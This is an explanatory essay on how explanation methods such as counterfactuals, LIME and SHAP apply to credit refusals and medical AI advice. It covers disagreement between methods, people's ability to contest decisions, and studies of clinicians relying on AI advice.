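The lender's score is already a weighted sum, so applying LIME to it would roughly recover the formula. If the lender applied LIME to the decision instead, all three inputs would get a weight of zero, because A is so far from the threshold that the lender would also refuse every slightly altered copy of A. To find any effect, the lender would have to widen the neighbourhood, and it is free to choose the width.

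Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no simple model will fit if the original model is highly irregular even close to the case being explained. They suggest measuring the fit and showing the user the result.

An example from the LIME paper shows how the method can help developers. A program that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism was right 94% of the time on test data. LIME's explanation of how it classified one message showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Explaining one decision was enough to expose a flaw in the whole model because the people reading the explanation knew what a sensible reason would look like and wanted to find mistakes.

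### Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory. Shapley values divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the payout is the gap between the applicant's score and the average score of a comparison group.

Imagine starting with the group's average score and revealing facts about the applicant one at a time. Each fact moves the expected score up or down. The size of the move may depend on which facts are already known, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. The Shapley value of input i is

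φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where F is the set of all inputs, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and f(S) is the expected score for someone of whom only the inputs in S are known. The second bracket is the difference that learning i makes. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way of dividing up the score that has three desirable properties: the values add up to the applicant's score, missing inputs receive nothing, and an input's share never falls when a change to the model makes that input contribute more.

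The order doesn't matter for the lender's formula because it only adds terms together. If the inputs are independent, each Shapley value is the input's weight multiplied by the gap between A's value and the group average. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 40 thousand and card use of 35%, and a fifth of applicants live in the penalised postcodes. Among approved applicants, the figures are 50 thousand, 20% and a tenth.

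| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Group's average score | 619.5 | 666 |
| Income | 2 × (30 − 40) = −20 | 2 × (30 − 50) = −40 |
| Card use | −1.5 × (60 − 35) = −37.5 | −1.5 × (60 − 20) = −60 |
| Postcode | −40 × (1 − 0.2) = −32 | −40 × (1 − 0.1) = −36 |
| A's score | 530 | 530 |

Both columns are correct. Card use is the first reason in each, but the second is the postcode in one and income in the other. A letter that gave A two reasons would therefore mention the postcode only if the lender had compared A with all applicants. The postcode also accounts for more than 30 points of the blame in both columns, although the lender would have refused A even without it.

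*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) reports that Regulation B and its official interpretations describe two comparisons American lenders may use, one with all applicants and one with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated a borrower who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of the available credit. The missed payments were the main reason for the low score when the borrower was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, but credit use was the main reason when the comparison was with people who had passed despite similar payment problems.

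The lender also has to decide what to assume about facts it hasn't yet revealed. It can draw them from the whole comparison group, or only from people who match A on the facts already revealed. If people in the penalised postcodes tend to earn less, the second approach blames the refusal less on A's low income and more on the postcode, because learning A's postcode already lowers A's expected income.

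The three methods thus give A different answers because they address different questions.

| Method | Question | Answer for A |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual search | What is the smallest change that would have brought approval? | Card use of 0% or an income of 75 thousand, depending on the distance measure |
| LIME | How does the score respond to changes near A's own data? | 2 points per thousand of income, −1.5 per percentage point of card use, −40 for the postcode |
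| SHAP | Which inputs account for the gap between A's score and a group's average? | Card use first, then the postcode or income, depending on the group |

### How often do the methods conflict?

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-one said they had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

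The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One dataset covered 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven inputs for each, and another covered 1,000 German loan applicants, with twenty inputs for each. On a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for several individuals, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Conflicts were generally worse on the loan data, perhaps because it had more inputs to rank.

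Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Some of these conflicts are expected, because LIME measures how steeply the score changes and SHAP measures how far A is from the average. The two can rank A's inputs differently without either being wrong. Practitioners in the interviews understood that the raw numbers were not comparable, but many still expected the rankings to match. A borrower who receives a list of reasons is even less likely to know which measure it is based on.

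More recent work on credit data finds the same pattern. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP agreed on eight of the ten most important inputs to a credit risk model overall, but not on their order. LIME's top input, the applicant's home ownership status, came eleventh under SHAP. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) used only SHAP and varied the model, using data on credit card customers in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest inputs had stable rankings, while the rankings of those in the middle varied a lot between models. The first reason in a refusal letter may therefore be fairly secure, but a letter that lists three or four could easily include some that another equally reasonable model would have ranked lower.

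*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. That would make practitioners' work easier, but agreement does not guarantee that either explanation tells the borrower why they were refused.

An examiner could instead test which explanation is the most faithful, but the proxies researchers use for faithfulness can conflict too. Suppose the lender tells A that card use was the reason. To check whether card use was sufficient for a refusal, the examiner can take the average approved applicant and substitute A's card use. The score falls to 606, so the lender would refuse, and the explanation passes. To check whether the refusal depended on card use, the examiner can give A the approved applicants' average of 20% instead. A's score rises only to 590, so the lender would still refuse, and the explanation fails.

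Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that tests of these two kinds can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A third test, which checks how well an explanation predicts changes in the output, can also produce a conflicting ranking. In their view, the general requirement of faithfulness leaves some choices open, and people have to justify those choices by the explanation's purpose. They examined a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons in refusal letters and found that the legal setting supported some of its choices but left others unresolved.

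### The limits of feature attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods like SHAP can be useless for predicting what would happen if an input changed. The proof applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the gap between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output for the comparison data. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, meet both conditions.

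The proof relies on the comparison data, which may include people very unlike the applicant. Someone could leave a model's behaviour near the applicant untouched and alter it elsewhere to give income any attribution they liked. Two models can therefore give income the same attribution even though a higher income would help the applicant under one and hurt them under the other. Nobody could tell from the attribution alone which model was in use. In the worst case, any rule for drawing conclusions from the attributions does no better than guessing.

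The theorem applies only to flexible classes of models, which generally include neural networks but not plain weighted sums. SHAP's negative value for A's postcode does mean that A would have scored higher without that postcode. But the lender's decision is not a weighted sum, because it jumps from no to yes at 620.

A Shapley value can mislead an applicant about what would have changed the decision. Applicant B, who was refused, has an income of 45 thousand, card use of 30% and a penalised postcode. An approved applicant has an income of 50 thousand, card use of 20% and a postcode that is not penalised. There are six possible orders in which to replace the approved applicant's facts with B's, one at a time. Card use changes the decision to a refusal in three of them, and the postcode does so in the other three. Income never does, so its Shapley value in this comparison is zero. But the lender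 would have approved B with an income of 52.5 thousand, so B would be wrong to conclude from the zero that a higher income would not have helped.

A worst case could be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether attributions could be used to tell which direction to change an input, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and two other methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the input sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

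They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. In one example, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to a group of ten inputs, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of detecting a real effect. The example assumes that the model's output can't change too abruptly. A lender should be able to run the model that many times, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

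SHAP's figures for A correctly account for the gap between A's score and the group's average, and a creditor that has to name the main factors it scored could reasonably use them. But the figures can mislead people who treat them as advice about what to change. To give that advice, a lender would do better to use counterfactual search and check each suggestion by running the model.

Correlated inputs cause further problems. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple models if some of the inputs are correlated, and that attributing the output to groups of inputs can avoid this problem. Sudjianto and Burakov similarly treat a borrower's balance, credit limit and percentage of credit used as one block. The percentage follows from the other two figures, so changing it alone would describe a borrower who could not exist.

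### When the lender chooses the explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that post-hoc explanations suit people who share a goal, such as developers looking for mistakes in their own model. A bank and the customer it has refused have opposing interests. The customer may want to challenge the decision, so the bank has an incentive to give whichever explanation is hardest to contest.

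The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings and the comparison data. It can also choose which model to explain, since many models can be about equally accurate. When Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to the same person and the same model, they got four noticeably different explanations. On the German loan data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. Providers can manipulate explanations deliberately, but they may also be able to get the explanation they want by choosing among defensible options.

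Bordt and colleagues argue that outside checks would not help much. An examiner with limited access can at best confirm that the explanation is consistent with the decision. An examiner with enough access to do more could test the decisions directly and would not need the explanation.

This is a strong argument against letting the lender decide what to explain, but it doesn't rule out every use of these methods. Bordt and colleagues say that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for its decision. That is plausible if the question is simply "why?", but whether the lender would have approved B at a different address has only one answer, whichever method is used. A regulator could set such questions itself and also fix the method, settings and comparison group in advance.

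The lender would still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the same medical data, and the models agreed on 94% of their predictions. For one patient on whom the models agreed, SHAP gave a different explanation for each model's prediction. Bordt and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations are arbitrary. But the models may have reached the same answer in different ways, in which case faithful explanations should differ. The CJEU's ruling entitles the customer to an explanation of the procedure the company actually applied, not one it might have used instead.

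The argument is strongest when the complaint is about discrimination. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) reviewed more than 300 publications and concluded that after-the-fact explanations cannot certify that a model judges different groups by the same standards. One reason is that this depends on what would happen if a person's group membership changed, which past data cannot establish without assumptions about cause and effect. An explanation can still be evidence of discrimination, as with the law student, but a lender can't prove there is none by presenting many innocent-looking explanations.

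### Ranking the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity. To find which methods best fit the Act, they weighted the ratings by how strongly they thought each article demanded each property. For Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, SHAP scored highest, at 0.80 out of 1. Anchors, which looks for a short if-then rule that covers the case, scored 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which combines rules with Shapley values, scored 0.67. By the same formula, DiCE, a counterfactual method, ties with RuleSHAP.

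The ranking is less reliable than its decimal scores make it seem. Sovrano and colleagues based the ratings on published literature, not new tests. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers revised every one. The order held when they changed the legal weights by up to 20%, but that check does not cover errors in the ratings themselves.

Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP top marks for including every input that influenced the output and no others, and gave LIME 2 out of 5. SHAP's rating looks doubtful for explaining a refusal, because Bilodeau and colleagues found that LIME was sometimes much better at showing whether an output was sensitive to an input. SHAP deserves its rating if Article 86 requires an account of how a score differs from the average, but not if it requires an account of what would have changed the decision. Sovrano and colleagues describe their scores as a guide to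 promising methods, not as proof of compliance.

### Models simple enough to read

Sovrano and colleagues compared only methods for explaining black boxes, not models that people can read directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use readable models for all high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards. A readable model might be a points table, a short list of rules or a formula like the lender's. Bordt and colleagues also favour readable models wherever society is unwilling to give the company any discretion.

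Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) support this position with a dilemma in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. If an explanation matched a black box in every respect, people could read the explanation, so the model would no longer be a black box. Any explanation of a true black box must therefore be unfaithful, or at least of unknown faithfulness. This is a good objection to methods like LIME, which replace the original with a simpler model, but it works less well against counterfactual explanations. The statement that A needed an income of 75 thousand is exactly true, and it isn't meant to describe the rest of the model.

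The main advantage of a readable model is that anyone with the formula can work out the answers to their questions, so the lender no longer controls which questions get answered. The lender still has to choose which reasons to put in a letter, but a customer or a court can check whether it left out something important. This only works if the model is short. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction that depends on hundreds of inputs, even if every weight is visible.

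Critics worry that readable models are less accurate. Rudin replies that the difference is often small or non-existent for data in tables with meaningful columns. Bordt and colleagues' medical example fits this claim, since a simple linear regression performed about as well as their more complicated model. But that example uses one dataset, which doesn't concern credit.

Sudjianto and Burakov explain how a simple model could lose accuracy in lending. A conventional scorecard treats using 85% of a card's limit as the same evidence of risk whether the borrower has fifteen years of prompt payments or a two-year record with recent arrears. A more flexible model can distinguish these borrowers. In their simulation, the length of a borrower's credit history could count for or against them depending on how much credit they were using, and the conventional measure often failed to detect this. A developer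 who knows about such an effect can add a term for it and keep the scorecard readable, although every extra term makes it longer.

Sudjianto and Burakov built that effect into their simulated data, so the data can't show how much accuracy real lenders would lose. The loss probably varies from one lender to another. A supervisor could measure it by requiring a lender that wants to use an opaque model to build a readable one as well and compare the two models' errors on the same applicants.

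## Do explanations help people to challenge or correct decisions?

An applicant who is refused credit can accept the decision and find out what to change before applying again, which researchers call recourse. The applicant can instead argue that the decision was wrong and ask the lender to reverse it, which is called contestation. Applicant B, who missed the approval score of 620 by 15 points, could seek recourse by cutting card use from 30% to 20%. Knowing this does not help B show that the refusal was a mistake.

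Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that seeking recourse and contesting a decision rest on different assumptions. People who want recourse assume that the decision was sound and the advice faithful. People who contest a decision suspect an error, which the lender may prefer them not to find. The two groups also need different facts, because advice has to concern things a person can change, such as savings, while grounds for complaint often concern things nobody can easily change, such as race or age. One counterfactual explanation will therefore rarely serve both purposes.

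### When is a decision wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two senses in which a decision can be correct. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, but can't observe this. A decision is normatively correct if it matches that fact, so a lender whose decisions were all normatively correct would approve exactly the applicants who would repay.

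No lender can manage this, because it has to predict repayment from features such as income. It therefore chooses a threshold τ and approves an applicant with features x if

P(Y = 1 | X = x) > τ

where Y = 1 means that the applicant will repay. A decision that follows this rule is epistemically correct: it is right given the applicant's features and the risk the lender has chosen to accept. The lender doesn't know the true probability either. Its actual decision depends on the model's estimate and on the data in its files, and both can be wrong.

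Suppose the lender approves people whose chance of repaying is above 90%. If 85% of people with B's features repay, refusing B is epistemically correct, even if B would have repaid. If 95% of them repay but the model estimated 85%, refusing B is epistemically incorrect, even if B would have defaulted.

Both definitions hold decision-makers to their own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this approach because few disputes reach a court and because a lender that wants reliable borrowers has its own reason to correct a mistake about B. They leave aside objections to the standards themselves, such as complaints that a threshold is too strict or that the data reflects past discrimination.

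### An error somewhere nearby

Many scholars hope that people will contest decisions by spotting something absurd in an explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues examine how much such an absurdity could prove in the best case, when the person is right that it is absurd.

Suppose B learns from a counterfactual explanation that the lender would have approved someone with the same income and card use who lived one street away, outside the listed postcodes. B thinks that two such similar people should get the same decision. If B is right, the lender must be wrong about one of them, but its mistake may be approving the neighbour rather than refusing B. B may also be wrong, because some sharp differences are justified. For example, a lender can reasonably approve an applicant aged 18 and refuse one aged 17, because the law treats them differently.

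LIME, which estimates how a model's output responds to small changes near the person's case, supports an even weaker conclusion. Suppose it shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. If the applicant is right that this makes no sense, and LIME's simple model fits the lending model closely enough, then some of the lending model's probabilities for similar cases must be wrong. But the decisions in those cases could all still be right, because a probability can be wrong by several percentage points without crossing the approval threshold.

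Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar result for Anchors, which finds a short rule that is nearly always enough to produce the model's decision. An applicant who believes that a high salary is sufficient for approval might learn that the model treats an unstable job history as sufficient for refusal. Their theorem again shows only that the error is somewhere in the neighbourhood. But if a high salary were sufficient, and the applicant had one, the refusal would be wrong whatever Anchors found. The hard part is establishing that a high salary is sufficient, and Anchors can't help with that.

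Most models make some errors, so Freiesleben and colleagues treat these conflicts as a starting point for investigation, not as grounds for reversal. They expect the same to be true of other explanation methods, including mechanistic interpretability, but haven't proved it.

### Evidence that could reverse a decision

They argue that a reversal could be justified by evidence that equally good models make different predictions about the person, that the data about the person is wrong, or that the model did not account for a relevant fact.

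Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, so the same procedure could have produced many models that perform about equally well overall but decide some people's cases differently. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 30 approve B while 70 refuse. Only one answer can be correct, so at least 30 of the models are wrong about B. If the lender has no good reason to think its own model is better than the others, and its data about B is accurate, the chance that it decided B's case wrongly is at least 30%. In general, the chance of error is at least the share of models that give the less common answer.

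This tells B how much the refusal depended on luck, but it is a weaker reason to reverse the decision than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest. The smaller share can't exceed one half, so the theorem can't show that a refusal was more likely wrong than right. Even if 90 of the 100 models would have approved B, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of error is at least 10%, because the majority could be mistaken. Such a result is still a good reason for a human to review the case.

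No one could learn about this disagreement from the deployed model's output, or even from a complete understanding of that model. They would have to build the other models using the training data and training procedure, which usually only the lender or its supplier could do. Freiesleben and colleagues would require a random sample of models, drawn without regard to B's data, so that the lender couldn't pick models that agree with its decision.

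Wrong data is a simpler problem. Huang and Grote imagine that a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because an outdated record shows her debts as too high for her income. A counterfactual explanation could expose the error if it gave the debt-to-income ratio she needed, because Aisha would see that hers was already lower. But the explanation might just as easily mention something else. Showing Aisha her file would be more reliable. Freiesleben and colleagues would also give her "what-if" access, which would let her run the model on other inputs a limited number of times. If Aisha can prove the correct ratio and the model approves her with it, the bank can't defend the refusal without doubting its own model.

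Finally, a person may have information that the model did not use. If a detection program flags a student for cheating, the student could produce earlier drafts or a document's version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for ideal predictors, extra information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But real predictors are not ideal, and the school has no model for weighing this evidence, so the student has to persuade a teacher, who must judge how much the drafts should count.

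Explanations can help people find such facts. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that the risk would not be high if Yaojun ate meat or dairy. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and people with that condition tend to have too much iron. Yaojun can learn from the explanation which medical fact to mention, although the explanation does not prove the prediction wrong.

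Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this evidence. The case is good for personal data, which people have a right to correct, and for new facts, because people have a right to state their point of view. It is harder to make for predictive multiplicity, because the CJEU referred to the procedure "actually applied", and the lender did not apply the other 99 models to B.

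### Enough to start a review

According to Huang and Grote, people can contest a decision if they have information that shows a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review. Freiesleben and colleagues set a higher bar by asking what would be enough to overturn the decision. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers comes from this difference.

Counterfactual explanations are most useful for challenging discrimination. If an employer would have interviewed a candidate had the candidate been white, the candidate has grounds for complaint without showing who would have done the job best, because the decision's dependence on race is itself wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues' theorems concern mistaken predictions, so they do not count against this use.

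The candidate still has to receive the right counterfactual. An employer could truthfully reply that another year of experience would have led to an interview. Huang and Grote argue that candidates should be able to rely on any true counterfactual, even if a smaller change would also have reversed the decision. But someone has to find that counterfactual, which may involve changing several characteristics at once. For example, a model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Checking every combination of three protected characteristics takes seven tests, and checking ten takes 1,023, even if each characteristic has only one alternative value.

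Huang and Grote therefore propose that people put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and has seen similar cases. This would make it harder for the employer to offer only convenient explanations. The number of questions has to be limited because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost would be tolerable.

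### A right to know the rules

Kyle Behm's case shows how much such help can matter. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. All the applications included personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, complained to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the tests were discriminatory.

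Vredenburgh (2022) uses the case in *The Right to Explanation* to argue that evidence alone is not enough. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not have known what to make of a "red" score. To object to a criterion, they need to know why the employer considers it relevant. An applicant who learns that an employer rejected them over a credit score, for instance, may not realise that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign.

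Vredenburgh bases the right to explanation on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which is the ability to influence an institution's rules, plan their lives around those rules and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. This interest is strong when people can't realistically avoid the institution.

However, Vredenburgh does not think this gives people a right to the causal history of the decision made about them. Decision-makers owe people the general rules, the main reasons for those rules, and information about what generally causes the outcomes the rules reward, such as repaying a loan. They must also give people free access to experts. Vredenburgh's defence of a right to explanation therefore supports a simple form of model-level understanding.

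Vredenburgh's best example is a program the Australian government used to detect welfare overpayments. It estimated people's fortnightly income by spreading their annual income evenly over the year. Seasonal workers who had properly claimed benefits while out of work therefore appeared to have been earning at the time, and the program sent them mistaken debt notices. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without a detailed account of their own case.

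The Australian rule was short and applied to everyone, like the lender's formula. For a neural network, Vredenburgh suggests describing the rules with a simpler model that approximates the network, but acknowledges that a misleading summary could give people an illusion of understanding. Where a decision seriously harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, Vredenburgh would rule out procedures so opaque that people can't adapt to them.

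Karlan and Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation*, deny that people have a right to an explanation in most cases, including for a specific bureaucratic decision. Huang and Grote report that critics often worry the right would hold algorithms to a higher standard than other institutions. Some would prefer independent bodies to test the systems, as they do medicines. Testing could prevent many mistakes, but people would still need some way to object to the rest.

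### A sound justification with a different cause

Górski argues that a technical explanation alone is not enough and that refused borrowers also need a legal justification. The argument relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the argument that supports it. Górski compares a bank that uses a credit agency to a court that consults an expert. A Polish court usually follows the expert's opinion, but it can't justify a judgment merely by saying that the expert decided. Górski also cites studies in which lawyers did not know how to interpret the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP.

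Applicant B's case shows that a justification can leave out a deciding factor. Suppose the lender writes that an income of 45 thousand and card use of 30% leave too little margin for the loan, and cites the relevant terms and legal provisions. The facts are correct and the argument may well be sound. But the lender approves people with the same figures who live elsewhere, so the postcode made the difference. B could check every step of the letter without discovering this.

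Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, using the applicant's data and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. That would make justifications cheaper and probably easier to read, but it would also make persuasive arguments easy to produce for any refusal, whatever had caused it.

Still, a justification commits the lender to the general claim that those figures are too risky for any applicant. A supervisor who could see the lender's other decisions would find approvals that contradict the letter, but B sees only one decision. B needs a causal account to find out that the postcode affected the decision, and then a justification to learn whether the lender can defend using it. Górski's broad reading of the right to explanation includes both.

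### Do explanations help doctors to catch mistakes?

Doctors can reject an AI system's advice before it affects the patient. This has let researchers test whether explanations help doctors recognise bad advice.

People often fail to correct wrong AI suggestions that come without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong, and on those the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

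In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations would protect doctors from this effect. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate in the randomised study, and that adding visual explanations did not remove the harm.

More recent experiments with images have also found little benefit. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Each clinician judged 65 images without AI, then with a model's prediction, and then with an explanation that compared parts of the image with images from the training data. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the prediction and to 14.3 with the explanation, but the second improvement was not statistically significant. They also measured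 how often clinicians relied on the model when it was more accurate than they were and ignored it when it was less accurate. This rose only from 65.8% to 69.2%, which was not a significant change either.

With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. But some clinicians did worse with explanations, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand, such as their experience, predicted who would benefit. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a larger study with a similar average result. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction.

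Explanations in words look more promising at first. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. One group worked alone. The other three saw output from the language model GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

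Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice only partly support this.

| What the radiologist saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 75–88% | 63–80% |
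| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying text was correct. Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses far more often than those who saw a list, but no more often than those who saw almost no explanation. The reasoning seems instead to have made them readier to accept correct diagnoses. They accepted these slightly more often when the reasoning contained errors (94.0%) than when it was correct (90.8%), so they probably were not checking it closely.

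GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained in a regression that adjusted for the model's accuracy, but disappeared when the researchers kept only cases where GPT-4 was either right under every format or wrong under all of them.

Citations can mislead doctors too. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer 736 questions in total, first alone and then after seeing an AI answer with citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the AI, but in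 only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so those who already found the AI convincing may have read its sources more generously. Even so, the result casts doubt on the common remedy of having people form their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* reports that people who do this rely less on bad advice, but many of Chanda and colleagues' physicians gave up a correct answer even though they had formed their own judgement first.

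However, the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The effect of explanations may also depend on the user's experience. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises dermatology experiments in which explanations from language models made lay people more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better.

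The clearest benefit comes from outside medicine. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. When the AI's answer was wrong, 47.5% of responses were right if people saw a language model's explanation, compared with 27.5% if they saw only the answer. Explanations may help less in medicine because doctors have more to check. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, but a doctor who reads that a shadow on a scan suggests one disease rather than another has to judge the shadow as well as the reasoning.

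### Accuracy instead of explanation

The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that in medicine, an AI system's accuracy matters more than whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers discovered how it worked, and plausible theories about how treatments work have often misled doctors. London concluded that regulators should require rigorous proof that a system is accurate and reliable for a specific use.

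If doctors can't tell good advice from bad, improving the advice may do more for patients than explaining it. Experiments with clinicians lend this some support. Nicolson and colleagues' model had an average error of 9.4 days when it estimated age on its own, much lower than the clinicians' error with its help, although clinicians do not normally estimate age by eye. GPT-4 also outperformed every group of radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study.

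One reply is that a model that was accurate in testing may not stay accurate. Huang and Grote note that a test predicts later performance only if the test data is large enough and resembles the cases the system will handle. Patients change, and a model may have learned to rely on a coincidence in its data. Explanations sometimes reveal such a coincidence, as when LIME showed that a text classifier relied on the word "Posting". But Huang and Grote cite researchers who think that cleaning the data or detecting unusual inputs would work better.

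Others accept London's view only where little is at stake. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* cites a review for the view that opaque but accurate systems are acceptable for low-risk screening, while high-risk interventions need a thorough justification. This requirement is reasonable if the justification is meant to let patients and colleagues question the doctor's choice. It is less convincing as a safeguard against wrong advice, since explanations have so far done little to help doctors reject such advice.

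London's argument is also about whether to use a system, not what to do for the people it fails. Even if a model is right 95% of the time, Yaojun needs a way to show that this prediction is one of the 5% it gets wrong.

A model can be accurate at predicting the wrong thing. Huang and Grote mention a case in which developers used the cost of patients' care as a measure of how much care they needed. Patients who have trouble getting treatment cost less, so a model could predict costs accurately and still underestimate how ill those patients were. Testing how accurately the model predicted costs would not reveal the problem, and neither would an explanation of one patient's score, unless the reader already knew to ask what the score was supposed to measure.

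## What do supervisors and auditors need to know about a model as a whole?

The hospital developers who used the cost of care as a measure of the need for care made a design mistake. A reviewer could have caught it before the model scored any patients by asking what the score was supposed to measure and whether cost was a good substitute. Since 2011, American bank supervisors have told banks to ask this kind of question about their own models. Regulators of hiring tools and medical devices also want to know how a system treats people in general, and all these regulators rely mostly on behavioural evidence.

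### Design and results in banking

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance, known to bankers as SR 11-7, on the models that banks use to approve loans, value assets and measure risk. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks had relied on models that underestimated how much losses would coincide.

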